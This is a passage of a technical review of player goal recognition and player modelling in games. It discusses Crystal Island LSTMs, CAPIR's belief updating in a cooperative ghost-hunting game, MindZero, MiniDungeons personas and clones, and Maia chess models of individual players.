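| *Uncharted Discovery* (12 goals, baseline 13.5%): accuracy | 24.4% | 32.3% | 35.3% |
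| Sequences with the right goal at the end | 43.6% | 49.9% | 56.2% |
| Settling point, successful sequences only | 75.5% | 47.4% | 53.7% |
| Settling point, all sequences | 91.7% | 75.7% | 75.6% |

In *Crystal Island*, the LSTM settled on the correct goal about a third of the way through the sequences it got right, or roughly 29 actions into an average sequence of 86. In the other 29% of sequences, its prediction was still wrong just before the player completed her goal. The LSTM was the most accurate program in both games, but in *Uncharted Discovery* it did not settle meaningfully earlier than the older network.

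Checking whether a guess has settled requires the player's true goal, which isn't available in a running game. An assistant would have to use the program's confidence to decide when to act, and these measures don't test whether that confidence is reliable.

The figures are comparable only within one game, where all three programs used the same players and the same division of the data. *Multimodal Goal Recognition in Open-World Digital Games* (Min, Mott and colleagues, 2017) reports only 39.7% accuracy in a later version of *Crystal Island*, but it used a new group of 140 students and 12 narrower goals, and the majority baseline was 19.1%. As a rough guide, the best program was right about 2.5 times as often as the baseline in the original game, 2.6 times in *Uncharted Discovery* and 2.1 times in the later version.

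That last study also tracked the eyes of most of its players, adding an entry to the log whenever a player looked at an object for more than a quarter of a second. The eye data raised the LSTM's accuracy from 37.2% to 39.7% on 40 players kept out of the training data. The benefit is doubtful, because during training the eye data had lowered accuracy in three of the four LSTM set-ups, and the researchers chose the fourth for the final test.

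### Getting the labels from the game or the player

Tutorials and assigned quests tell players what to do, so they can supply labels for players' goals, provided that players follow the instructions. *Training Goal Recognition Online from Low-Level Inputs in an Action-Adventure Game* (Gold, 2010) used this approach in a small game resembling *The Legend of Zelda*. The game told each player to kill 20 monsters, find a treasure chest or return to the bank. It gave every instruction twice, once to train the goal-recognition program and once to test it.

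The program counted how often the player made each kind of move under each instruction, such as swinging her sword or heading for unexplored territory. The counts gave the probability of each move under each goal. At every new move, the program updated the probabilities of the three goals, allowing for the chance that the player had just changed goals. Gold set that chance by hand, normally using a 90% probability that she would keep her goal, but a 95% probability that she would take the treasure to the bank once she had found a chest.

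With 19 players, programs trained on each person were right 66% of the time, compared with 54% for hand-written rules of the kind common in the games industry and 33% for guessing. But the individually trained programs were not significantly better than a model trained on Gold's own play.

That changed when five of the players returned for another session. Their accuracy rose from 60% to at least 70%, and their personal models now clearly beat the one trained on someone else. The program had discarded their earlier data, so the improvement came from the players, who had become more consistent. Gold concludes that players need experience to develop a style. A tutorial is therefore a convenient source of labels but a poor time to learn a player's style. Quests that the game assigns later should work better.

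Assigned goals also show only how a player goes about killing monsters, not how often she would choose to. An AI playing in her place needs to know both, and would have to learn how often from periods when she was free to choose.

Goslen, Carpenter and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Player Plan Recognition in Digital Games with Multi-Task Multi-Label Learning*, asked players to state their goals. Their version of *Crystal Island* prompts students to plan by dragging a goal into place and adding the actions they intend to take. The 144 students could choose from 20 goals, which the researchers grouped into five categories, such as gathering information and forming a diagnosis. An LSTM then predicted the categories from what the players did next.

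The program achieved an average F-measure of 0.42, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed goals and false alarms. Some players had left old plans in the tool after carrying them out. When the researchers removed these plans from the data, the score rose to 0.45, but this also changed the answers they tested the program against. The result isn't comparable with the earlier accuracies, because a player could have several goals at once. It is closer to what a stand-in needs, though, because the labels are what players said they intended.

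### Learning a player's habits for each goal

A player's habits can also help reveal her goal. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of someone who leaves home for either a grocery store to the northeast or her workplace to the southeast. She could reach the store equally quickly by going north first or east first, but she always goes north first because she likes the park there. If she sets off east, a program that assumes only that people take efficient routes will rate both destinations equally likely, while one that also accounts for her habit will infer that she is going to work.

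GRAIL learns such habits by imitation learning, which means training a program to reproduce recorded actions. It takes recordings of an agent pursuing each goal and learns a separate policy for each one, a policy being a rule that gives an action for every situation. It then compares a new, unfinished sequence with each policy:

score(g) = −(1/T) × Σ ‖π_g(sₜ) − aₜ‖²

Here T is the number of actions seen, π_g(sₜ) is the action the policy for goal g would take in situation sₜ, and aₜ is the action the agent took. The formula averages the squared differences, and the goal with the highest score is chosen. Since the recordings include detours and mistakes, a detour that is typical of a goal counts as evidence for that goal.

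Elhadad and colleagues tested GRAIL on a small grid with up to six possible destinations and on a simulated robot arm with up to four targets. Neither test involved human players; the researchers scripted the grid paths, and a trained program moved the arm. On a grid version of the grocery problem, GRAIL identified the destination perfectly after seeing 20–40% of the path. GRAQL, an earlier program that learns the value of every move for each goal by trial and error, scored between 0.3 and 0.5, which is no better than chance.

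They also made the agent turn around needlessly before every step. The table gives the F1 scores, a form of the F-measure, with six destinations. "Cloning" is the version of GRAIL that copies recorded actions. "Adversarial" is a version (GAIL) that trains against a second network, which is trained to distinguish the imitated behaviour from the recordings.

| Paths | Share of path seen | GRAQL | GRAIL, cloning | GRAIL, adversarial |
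|---|---|---|---|---|
| With needless turns | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| With needless turns | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Shortest | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Shortest | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Cloning helped most when the agent behaved inefficiently. When the agent took the shortest path, cloning did worse than GRAQL, regardless of the number of destinations or how much of the path was observed. With the robot arm, cloning beat an earlier recogniser at every level of added noise after seeing 2% of the movement.

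The needless turns are an easy bad habit to learn, because the agent made them before every step in both the training and the test data. People's habits are less regular. GRAIL also needs recordings that someone has already sorted by goal. Seven per destination were enough on the grid, but at that rate a *Civilization IV* player would have to finish 42 matches, seven for each type of victory, before the program could recognise which victory she was pursuing. Recordings from other players would be quicker to collect but would contain other people's habits.

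### Goals that are not on the list

All of these programs choose from a list of goals the researchers wrote in advance. Suppose the student who picked up food in the dining hall wants to see how high she can stack it. The Markov logic network in the example still gives a 48% probability that she is going to test it, because its probabilities for the seven goals have to add up to 100%. GRAIL would likewise return the closest match from its list, even if no goal fit well. Elhadad and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that future versions detect unfamiliar goals.

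The *Crystal Island* accuracies don't show how serious the problem is. Ha and colleagues deleted what players did after their last listed goal. The 2014 study also deleted these actions, and describes them as mostly exploration for its own sake. The 2017 study did include one goal for off-task behaviour, but recognising that goal shows only that the student isn't working on the mystery.

People readily invent goals that no designer would have listed. In a New York University study, *Goals as reward-producing programs* (2025), Davidson, Todd and colleagues asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated room full of toys and furniture. A designer's list might include throwing a ball into a bin, but not every combination of objects, throwing positions and scoring rules a person could think of. Players also invent goals in commercial games, for instance by trying to win *Civilization*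 with a single city.

Adding "something else" to the list of goals is a partial remedy. The program then needs to know how likely each action is for a player with an unlisted goal. It could assume that all 19 types of action in *Crystal Island* are equally likely, at about 5% each. Suppose that even the best-fitting listed goal gives each of the player's last ten actions a probability of only 3%. If those actions count as independent evidence, they are about 276 times more likely under "something else" than under that goal. If "something else" started with a probability of 5%, it would rise to about 94%. An assistant could then hold back or ask the player what she is doing. But the probability of "something else" would also rise if a player pursued a listed goal in an unusual way.

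To name a goal that isn't on its list, a program would have to construct it. Davidson and colleagues wrote each invented game as a short computer program made from reusable parts such as objects, conditions and scoring rules. Such a program can be run on a record of play to measure progress, so a recogniser could in principle test goals it had constructed against a player's moves. But it would have to search an unlimited number of possible goals, and many would fit the same few moves equally well. That ambiguity also arises when an assistant helps to build a design it has never seen. The participants in the New York study described their games in words, so it is unknown how many of those games a program could have worked out by watching them play.

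## Recognising the current subtask in a cooperative game

The *Crystal Island* programs infer a player's goal but do nothing in the game. An assistant has to act while the player is still pursuing the goal, often before the goal is certain. *CAPIR* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2011) describes an assistant that works out which part of a level the player is working on and helps with it.

They tested it in *Collaborative Ghostbuster*, in which a shepherd and a dog have to kill three ghosts in a maze. The player controls the shepherd, who has the only gun, and the program controls the dog. Ghosts usually flee from anyone within four steps and the gun reaches only three, so the dog has to cut off their escape. When the dog moved at random, players chased ghosts hopelessly around obstacles, and a game could last the full 300 steps allowed.

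### Solving a level one ghost at a time

CAPIR treats the hunt for each ghost as a Markov decision process, which describes a decision problem with four components:

- S, the set of possible states, here the positions of the shepherd, the dog and the ghost
- A, the set of actions, here pairs of moves, one for the shepherd and one for the dog
- T, the probability that an action leads from one state to another
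- R, the reward for that change, here given only when the ghost dies

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards worth less. The program finds the value V of every state by applying this rule over and over until the values stop changing:

V(s) ← max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

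If killing the ghost is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, a state where the pair can certainly kill it on the next move is worth 1. A state one move earlier is worth 0.9, and a state two moves earlier is worth 0.81. The same calculation gives Q(s, a), the value of taking action a now and playing perfectly afterwards.

Solving the whole level this way would take too long. In a maze with 100 squares, three ghosts and two characters can occupy 100⁵ combinations of positions, or ten billion. If the level is split into one subtask per ghost, each subtask has only a million states. The program can solve the subtasks before play begins, but it then ignores any effect that chasing one ghost has on the others.

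During play, the program has to infer which ghost the player is after. It treats her as Boltzmann-rational and assumes she expects the dog to make the best reply to her move. A player who doesn't trust the dog might take a detour to head off a ghost herself, and the program could wrongly infer that she is after another ghost.

The dog then picks the action with the highest value of Σ B(i) × Qᵢ(s, a), where B(i) is the probability that the player is on subtask i. As in an assistance game, the dog shares the player's reward but doesn't know her target. Suppose it assigns a 40% probability to her chasing a ghost in the west and 30% to each of two ghosts in the east. If moving towards her target is worth 10 and moving the wrong way is worth 4, going east is worth 7.6 and going west 6.4. The dog therefore goes east, even though the western ghost is her most likely target. Sarratt and Jhala (2015)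 note in *RAPID* that a program like this may stay near two less likely targets instead of pursuing the most likely one.

The formula also values each action as if the dog will know her target from the next move on, so an action scores no higher for helping the dog learn that target. *POMCoP*, by Macindoe, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, corrects this by planning moves that reveal the player's intentions or hedge against being wrong about them.

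Twenty graduate students played each of five levels twice, once with CAPIR controlling the dog and once with an expert player from the research team controlling it. They didn't know which was which, and after each level they compared how useful the two dogs had been. On the first three levels, more than half of the ratings were "better" or "indistinguishable" for CAPIR's dog compared with the expert's. That is a lenient standard, because someone choosing at random between "better", "worse" and "indistinguishable" would give a favourable answer two thirds of the time.

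The finishing times are better evidence. With the program, they were close to those with the human expert on the first three levels, and only 4.3% longer on the fifth, which was larger and gave the ghosts more ways to escape. The program did worse on the fourth level, where one route through the maze could lead to any of the three ghosts. It always began by assigning them equal probability, so it needed several turns to identify the player's target, while the expert closed in sooner. A better prior, perhaps based on which ghosts the player usually hunts first, might have helped.

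### When the player changes her mind

A player may abandon one ghost because another has wandered closer. To account for such switches, CAPIR updates its belief about the player's current subtask in two steps. Before each action, it moves some of the probability from each subtask to the others. It then applies Bayes' rule to the observed action. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with a player who stays on her subtask 80% of the time.

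Suppose the program assigns a 95% probability to the player being on subtask A and 5% to B. She then takes two actions that are each four times as likely under B as under A. If the program assumes that she never switches subtasks, it multiplies the odds of B, 5 to 95, by four twice to get 80 to 95. The probability of B therefore rises to only 46%.

Now suppose it allows a 10% chance of a switch before each action. Its belief in B rises from 5% to 14% (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) before the first action and to 39% after it. The next chance of a switch raises the belief to 42%, and the second action raises it to 74%.

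| Actions favouring B | Belief in B, no switching | Belief in B, 10% chance of a switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| One | 17% | 39% |
| Two | 46% | 74% |
| Three | 77% | 90% |

If the program doesn't allow for the player switching subtasks, its estimate gets harder to correct the longer she works on one. Suppose it starts with even odds on subtasks A and B, then sees ten actions that each favour A by four to one. The odds on A now exceed a million to one. If the player switches to B, she has to take ten actions that favour B equally strongly to bring the odds back to even, and by then she may have finished without help.

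With a 10% chance of a switch, the probability the program assigns to A never rises above about 96%, however long the player pursues A. This lets the program recognise a real switch quickly, but two steps around an obstacle can raise the probability of B from its minimum to 72%. The dog may then run off while the player is still hunting the first ghost.

Sarratt and Jhala measured this tradeoff in *Cops and Robbers*, a maze game in which two cops must reach the same robber together. They compared ordinary Bayesian updating with a version that mixes some of the starting belief back in after every action, so that no target becomes too improbable to recover. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) describes the same method for working with unfamiliar teammates who may change. The *Cops and Robbers* test used three programs as teammates. One kept the same target, one switched on the eighth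 turn and one switched at random. All three made some random moves.

After a switch, the mixing version identified the new target significantly sooner in six of ten comparisons. In one maze, it did so after one action on average instead of five. It also finished in significantly fewer steps in nine of fifteen comparisons and in significantly more in one.

But the method was sometimes wrong more often than ordinary updating. In one maze with the randomly switching teammate, it had the right target at 36% of steps, compared with 41%. Sarratt and Jhala take such cases as a sign that noisy behaviour can mislead it. The pair still finished that maze in 29 steps instead of 35, so recovering quickly may matter more than being right more often.

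### Copying the player or complementing her

Once an assistant knows the subtask, it can do what the player is doing or something different that helps her. Two people can build the same wall side by side, but two hunters who approach a ghost from the same direction will drive it away. CAPIR doesn't need a rule for choosing between these kinds of help because it plans for pairs of moves. If the shepherd comes from the left, it can work out whether the dog should block the right.

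An assistant without such a plan needs another way to decide what counts as help. In *A Framework for Complementary Companion Character Behavior in Video Games*, Scott and Khosmood (2018) extend an earlier system in which a companion learned to copy the player. They point out that a copying companion never does anything useful that the player hasn't already done, and doesn't know what its actions will lead to. But a companion that ignores the player's habits may keep doing something she is deliberately avoiding.

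Four proposed rules guide the companion's actions. It should first remove anything that blocks the player's next action. If nothing does, it should improve a measure the developer has chosen, such as score or health. It should not make the player's next action impossible for the sake of a higher score. It should also choose roughly the same mix of actions as the player, with occasional experiments.

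This was tried in *Lord of Towers*, where the player builds and repairs defences against waves of enemies. The companion program learns from the player's earlier actions to predict her next one. If that action isn't possible yet, the companion looks for one that would make it possible. Otherwise it may help with her current action, start on the next one while she finishes, or do whatever most improves the state of the game without getting in her way. To compare actions, it saves the game, tries each one at high speed, scores the result and reloads. The screen went black during these trials, which annoyed players.

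Twenty-five students on a game design course played for 20 minutes. Seven named the companion as a strength before they knew the study was about it. Others complained that it wasted resources, and some thought it acted at random. Scott and Khosmood suggest that some players may want full control over what they spend. The study didn't include the copying companion, so it doesn't show that complementing the player works better than copying. The developer's measure is also the same for everyone, so a player who likes to save resources may get a companion that spends them.

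An agent can have a correct belief about its partner and still choose an unhelpful action. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), a study of language-model agents in a cooking game, treats this as a separate kind of failure. It measures how often an agent that tracks its partner still chooses an action that is out of date, duplicates the partner's work or fails to complement it.

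### Asking instead of guessing

An assistant can also ask the player what she wants. *Leveraging Communication for Player Modeling and Cooperative Play* (Sarratt, 2014) proposes this for when the assistant has seen few actions or her behaviour doesn't fit any one goal. The assistant might ask how she feels about collecting coins, for example, and plan around the answer. The paper is a plan for a doctoral project and has no test results. In Sarratt's later *Adapting Plans Through Communication with Unknown Teammates* (2016), the agent finds where its predictions are uncertain and asks for the missing information.

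Whether a question is worthwhile depends on how far a mistake would set the player back. Suppose that correct help saves her ten turns, wrong help wastes five and answering a question takes two. An assistant that is 50% sure saves her 2.5 turns on average by acting on its guess and eight by asking. Guessing is better only when the assistant is more than about 87% sure.

In the switching example, the assistant starts out 95% sure of A and has no reason to ask. One action that favours B lowers this to 83% if the model doesn't allow for switching and to 61% if it does, so under either setting the assistant would interrupt the player after a single stray move. If interruptions annoy her, the penalty for asking should be higher than two turns.

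### Proposing goals at each step

CAPIR needs someone to list the subtasks in advance. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains small language models to propose a person's goals. After each action, the model writes several hypotheses about what the person wants and gives each a probability.

The training data doesn't include the person's true goals. Instead, a planner or a second language model estimates how likely the observed actions would be under each hypothesis. The model then earns this reward:

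reward = Σ qᵢ log[P(actions | goal i) × P(goal i)] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

Here qᵢ is the probability the model assigned to goal i. The first sum rewards goals that explain the actions and are plausible to begin with. Without the plausibility term, the model could explain nearly any action by inferring that the person wants every object in the house. The second part is an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over several goals.

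Together they favour the answer that Bayes' rule would give. Suppose the product in brackets is 0.08 for one goal and 0.02 for another. Assigning them probabilities of 80% and 20% scores −2.30, while assigning 100% to the first goal or 50% to each scores −2.53.

The first test took place on a small grid, where a simulated person wanted to put two of eight objects next to each other. The assistant predicted which one the person would fetch first and went for the other. The second test used a simulated home, with tasks such as setting the table. Twelve students then did four of the household tasks themselves. Speed-up is the time taken without help divided by the time with help, minus one, so a speed-up of 25% cuts the time by a fifth.

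| Model inferring the goal | Grid | Household, simulated person | Household, 12 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Same model after MindZero training | 23.0% | 19.1% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0% | 17.7% | 23.4% |

A larger version of the trained model reached 24.5% on the grid. Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better than MindZero with real people, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the grid, Gemini gave no speed-up because its guesses kept changing, so the assistant kept turning around and never picked up an object before the task ended. The grid comparison is somewhat unfair because only MindZero was told that the person always fetches the nearer object first.

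Zhang and colleagues warn of "large penalties" when an assistant helps towards the wrong goal too early and has to change course. They don't give a separate figure for the penalty, but other results suggest its size. When they trained the household model to give only its best guess, the speed-up fell from 19.1% to 10.3%. Without the entropy bonus, which keeps the model from becoming certain too soon, it fell to 5.2%. Bad guesses can also be worse than no help. On one household task, people took an average of 58 steps with the untrained model and 47 alone.

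MindZero depends less on a list of goals than CAPIR does, but in the household test it still builds goals from a given set of five types of task, eleven kinds of object and five destinations. Its instructions also state that the person will keep to one task, so the test doesn't show how well it would follow someone who switches from setting the table to loading the dishwasher.

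## Predicting a particular player's moves in chess and MiniDungeons

CAPIR's dog predicts the player's next move from her likely goal, whereas an action model would predict it from her past moves. A study of a small dungeon game compared these approaches directly, and research on chess shows how well a program can predict moves by learning from past ones.

### Personas and clones

In *Personas versus Clones for Player Decision Modeling*, Holmgård, Liapis and colleagues used *MiniDungeons*, a turn-based game in which a hero explores a 12-by-12-square maze. The hero starts with 40 health points and dies at zero. The hero loses 5 to 14 points to each monster and regains up to 10 from each potion. Treasure only adds to a counter, so a detour to collect it reflects the player's preference rather than an attempt to survive. The researchers recorded 38 people playing ten levels each, for a total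 of 380 recordings.

A procedural persona is an agent that pursues aims a designer has written as utilities, which are numbers for how much each event is worth. All five personas in the study get 0.5 for reaching the exit and lose 0.01 per step, except the Runner, which loses 0.02 per step. The Monster Killer also gets 1 for each monster it kills, the Treasure Collector gets 1 for each treasure, and the Survivalist loses 1 for dying. The Exit persona has no other aims. A 20-step detour to a treasure is therefore worthwhile for the Treasure Collector, which gains 1 and loses 0.2, but not for the other four.

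A clone is an agent trained to reproduce one player's recorded actions. Holmgård and colleagues evolved both clones and personas. They started with 100 random agents, then repeatedly kept the best and altered copies of them. They selected personas by the utility earned and clones by how often their actions matched the player's. Each agent was trained on nine levels and tested on the tenth.

The researchers measured agreement in two ways. For action agreement, they put the agent into every position in a recording and counted how often it chose the player's next step. For tactical agreement, they counted how often the agent's next encounter (a monster, potion, treasure or exit) matched the player's. Suppose a player walks six steps to a treasure. An agent that matches five of those steps but would have gone to a potion gets 5/6 for action agreement and 0 for tactical agreement.

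| Agent | Action agreement | Tactical agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Clones | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Agents trained on the test recording itself | 0.81 | 0.61 |

Clones captured human decisions better than personas did. Their lead was small but statistically significant for single actions, and larger for tactical choices, which matter more to an AI playing in someone's place. The paper's abstract concludes that personas can capture human decisions as well as clones can, which is nearly true for single actions.

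Personas did this well partly because no agent of this kind could do much better. All the agents used the same simple controller, whose inputs are little more than the distances to the nearest objects. Even when the researchers trained and tested it on the same recording, action agreement reached only 0.81. Agents trained this way also had lower tactical agreement than the clones, so they had learned the player's individual actions better than her plans.

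The other reason is that most players seemed to have the same goal, collecting treasure. The Treasure Collector was the best match for 326 of the 380 recordings by action agreement and for 329 by tactical agreement. A majority baseline that always chose this persona would usually have picked the best match.

The result is still encouraging for models built on goals. A designer's guesses about what players want predicted their actions almost as well as agents trained on their play, without needing any recordings. But the study doesn't show that such a model can tell one player from another. Holmgård and colleagues suggest starting with a persona and using a player's departures from it to evolve new utilities. This would produce a preference model with that player's own weights, much like the one Sato and colleagues fitted to players of their role-playing game.

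### Why a chess engine predicts people poorly

Nearly everyone who plays chess is trying to win, but knowing that goal does not seem to be enough to predict their moves, because even engines that are very good at winning often choose different ones. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) compared engines' moves with those of human players in games from Lichess, a large online chess site. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, chose the same move as the human player only 33–41% of the time. Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, reached 46% at best.

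Chess sites often weaken an engine by limiting how many moves ahead it can look. This makes the engine easier to beat but no better at predicting weak players' moves. Every weakened version of Stockfish predicted strong players better than weak ones, and the versions that looked furthest ahead were generally the best at predicting even weak players. Weak players therefore differ from strong ones in more than how far ahead they look.

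The Boltzmann-rational model also has this problem, because it treats two equally bad moves as equally likely. In practice, one may be a trap that most beginners fall into, while the other is a move nobody would consider.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia to learn such differences. It has the same kind of neural network as Leela but learns from human games to predict a person's next move. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band, from 1100 to 1900. A rating measures skill from game results, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of the time.

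The best version of Maia predicted 52.9% of moves, and each version did best on players at or just above the level it had trained on. Maia doesn't look ahead. When the researchers added a search through possible continuations, which makes an engine stronger, accuracy fell by 5–10 percentage points.

These figures are now out of date. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine versions with a single model that takes both players' ratings into account. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which correctly predicted 57.1% of moves in a common test set of blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes. On the same positions, Maia scored 51.6%, Maia-2 52.0%, and Allie, a much larger model that uses the whole sequence of moves, 55.9%.

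Maia-3 takes as input the previous seven positions as well as the current one. A perfect player could ignore most of that history, but Monroe and colleagues point out that people form plans, which their earlier moves may reveal. Including the earlier positions improved the predictions. Past moves may therefore help a program partly because it implicitly infers what the player is trying to do.

### Learning one player's habits

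All of these models predict what people at a given level tend to do. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) adapted Maia to individual players by training it further on each player's games. They made 400 such models and compared each with the standard version of Maia closest to the player's rating.

| Games by the player | Nearest standard Maia | Maia tuned to the player |
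|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

Training the model on 1,000 of a player's games made its predictions worse, probably because it learned chance patterns in those games as if they were the player's habits. Even 5,000 games improved accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that playing 5,000 games takes about 1,000 hours and that fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many.

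Their own method, Maia4All, needs only 20 games. It describes each player by a vector, a list of numbers that adjusts the model's predictions. The researchers first trained Maia-2 on "prototypes", players with long game histories who were spread evenly across skill levels. For a new player, another network finds the prototypes who play most like her and averages their vectors. The program then adjusts this average to fit her games, without changing the rest of the model.

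With 20 games from each new player, move-prediction accuracy rose from 51.4% to 53.2%, about the same gain as the older method got from 5,000 games. With 500 games it reached 53.7%, so most of the gain came from the first 20. Starting from the player's rating instead of from similar players gave 52.5% with 20 games.

Pooling data across players doesn't always work so well. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes another method that trained shared components on data from 16,181 amateurs. The method performed substantially worse when trained on only a few hundred players, and also on higher-rated players, who play more alike.

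Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, added personal vectors to a system based on Maia-3. The vectors began to improve predictions after about 60 of a player's moves, or roughly two games, but only slightly. They reduced prediction loss by 1.1% for club players and 0.4% for players rated above 2500. Prediction loss is lower when a model gives more probability to the moves people actually played. Among club players, predictions improved most for the weakest. The study is a preprint by a single author, but it suggests that a player's identity adds little once a model has her rating and recent moves.

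No model could predict close to 100% of a player's moves, because people don't always make the same move in the same position. A worse copy of the player can even have higher accuracy. Suppose a player opens with her king's pawn in 60% of games and her queen's pawn in the rest. A program that always predicts the king's pawn is right 60% of the time. One that mixes the two openings in the same proportions matches her in only 52% of games (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), although an opponent would find it more like her.

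*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) makes the same criticism of accuracy. It adapts Maia-2 to 16 world champions and adds a limited search. With the search, the models matched fewer of the champions' moves but came closer to their style, as measured by comparing distributions of behaviour. A stand-in needs to do well on that kind of measure, because nobody will check whether each move is exactly the one the player would have made. Move-matching also returns the model to the player's real game after every guess, so it doesn't show how errors would build up if the model played on alone.

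### Recognising a player from her games

A model can be wrong about nearly half of a chess player's moves and still identify the player. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran all 400 of their personal models on 100 games by an unknown player and chose the model that predicted the most moves correctly. That model belonged to the right player 98.3% of the time, compared with 0.25% for random guessing.

This works because small differences in accuracy add up over many moves. A hundred games with about 40 usable moves each contain 4,000 moves. If the right model predicts 55% of them and a wrong one 50%, their expected scores are 2,200 and 2,000. Each score typically varies by only about 32 through chance, so the right model nearly always scores higher.

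The method relies largely on openings, which players repeat from game to game. With only ten games, it identified 86% of players when it used every move, 47% when it left out the first five moves by each side, and 11% when it left out the first fifteen. Later moves are less distinctive, but they matter more for a stand-in that takes over mid-game.

Maia4All's matching network needs fewer games. Tang and colleagues report that it picked the right player from 1,100 candidates 89% of the time after 20 games. But the candidates were the prototypes it had trained on, so this is easier than recognising people from a few games each.

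McIlroy-Young and colleagues warn that models that copy a particular person's play could be used to identify anonymous players, and that an opponent could practise against a copy of someone before meeting her. If a game company built a good stand-in for a player, her rivals could practise against it too.

### Style and skill

An AI that stands in for a player has to separate her style from her skill if it is to keep her style while playing better than she does. Lin's doctoral dissertation, *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), treats style as the part of decision-making that comes from beliefs, values and preferences. It contrasts style with rational performance, which AI research favours because it is easier to measure. On this view, a chess player's love of early attacks is part of her style, while overlooking a threat to her queen is a lack of skill.

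Chess ratings measure skill separately, so they can be used to check whether a model distinguishes a player's skill from her other characteristics. Encoding strength in the player's vector would add little to Carlson's system, because it already receives her rating as a separate input. When Carlson tried to predict ratings from the vectors, they explained only 12% of the variation among club players and 16% among those above 2500, so most of what the vectors contain is something other than skill.

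That separation becomes harder with little data. Carlson also tried starting a new player's vector from those of similar players, as Maia4All does. This made the vectors useful immediately, but they contained four times as much information about rating, because players who resemble each other usually play at a similar level.

In principle, a stand-in could keep a player's vector and set the rating a few hundred points higher. The result might not feel like her play, though, because style and skill are not independent. A bold attack that suits her against weak opponents may make no sense for a player who can see the refutation.

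Skill also affects whether goals or past moves predict a player better. Carlson used Maia-3 to generate 16 likely moves and gave a small network Stockfish's evaluation of each. These evaluations reduced prediction loss by 2.3% for players rated 2800–2900 and by 9.6% for those rated above 3000. They helped most where the move Maia-3 rated most likely failed for a tactical reason and the player had avoided it. In Go, a similar addition improved predictions for professionals but made almost no difference for strong amateurs.

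Search lowered Maia's accuracy on ordinary players but helps with the strongest, because an expert's moves follow more closely from her goal. A program can predict many of them by working out what would achieve that goal. A weaker player's moves depend more on habits and oversights, which a program has to learn from examples. *Amadeus* (2026), a study of eight elite grandmasters, uses both search and learning from examples. It gives each grandmaster a personal vector, and it adjusts the choice of moves with Stockfish because its base model had learned from players of widely varying strength.

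### Whether to copy her mistakes

A personal model also learns a player's blunders. McIlroy-Young and colleagues repeated their identification test using only moves that lowered the player's chance of winning by more than ten percentage points. Accuracy rose slightly, from 98.3% to 98.9%. Players evidently make distinctive mistakes, and the models reproduce them. A faithful stand-in would therefore lose games in the same ways the player usually does.

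A model that predicts a player's mistakes can help an advisor. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest looking for blunders that the player's own model gives more probability than the standard Maia does. She tends to make these mistakes and similar players often avoid them, so she should be able to learn to avoid them too. A coach could build exercises from these mistakes.

An AI that plays in a weak player's place has to avoid the player's mistakes, and recent work suggests that a model of weak play may already contain the information needed to do so. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied Maia-2 in positions where it blunders when set to a low rating but finds the best move when set to a high one. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the model's internal state. The classifiers were about 96% accurate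 at every rating. So when Maia-2 imitates a beginner who leaves a piece under attack, its internal state still represents the attack.

The researchers then retrained only the model's last layer, which turns the internal state into a choice of move. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. When they trained this layer only on the model's internal states at its highest rating, the share still reached 80.0%. These figures apply only to the selected positions, and to models of rating bands rather than individual players. They also describe what Maia-2 represents, which may differ from what a beginner knows.

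The repair was also narrow. Jiao and colleagues trained a separate layer for each of 71 concepts, and these layers mostly did worse than the original model on positions involving other concepts. Someone would therefore have to decide which kinds of mistake to correct and check that each correction hadn't damaged the rest of the player's game.

In all of this, an engine decided what counted as a mistake. A stand-in for a player can use an engine in a simple way, by ruling out any move that lowers the chance of winning by more than a set amount. Suppose the stand-in would make a quiet move 50% of the time, sacrifice a pawn to attack 30% of the time and leave its queen undefended 20% of the time. According to the engine, the sacrifice lowers the chance of winning by 6 percentage points and the queen move lowers it by 40. With a limit of ten points, the stand-in no longer leaves its queen undefended,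 and it plays the sacrifice 37.5% of the time. With a limit of five points, it always makes the quiet move.

Both limits rule out the obvious blunder, but the stricter one also rules out a risk that the player may enjoy taking. The engine can estimate how much the sacrifice weakens her position, but not whether she minds. Even recognising a sacrifice can be difficult. Carlson labelled many types of move automatically but left out sacrifices, because whether a player has really given something up depends on how far ahead one looks, and deciding whether she got enough in return takes judgement.

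How often a player makes a move isn't enough to tell whether it reflects her tastes or an error. If she offers the same pawn in every game, she probably means to, but she may also leave the same piece undefended in every game because she has never noticed the danger. A theorem about preference inference shows that no other pattern in her moves can separate tastes from errors without further assumptions. A program could learn more by showing her the move afterwards and asking whether she would play it again.

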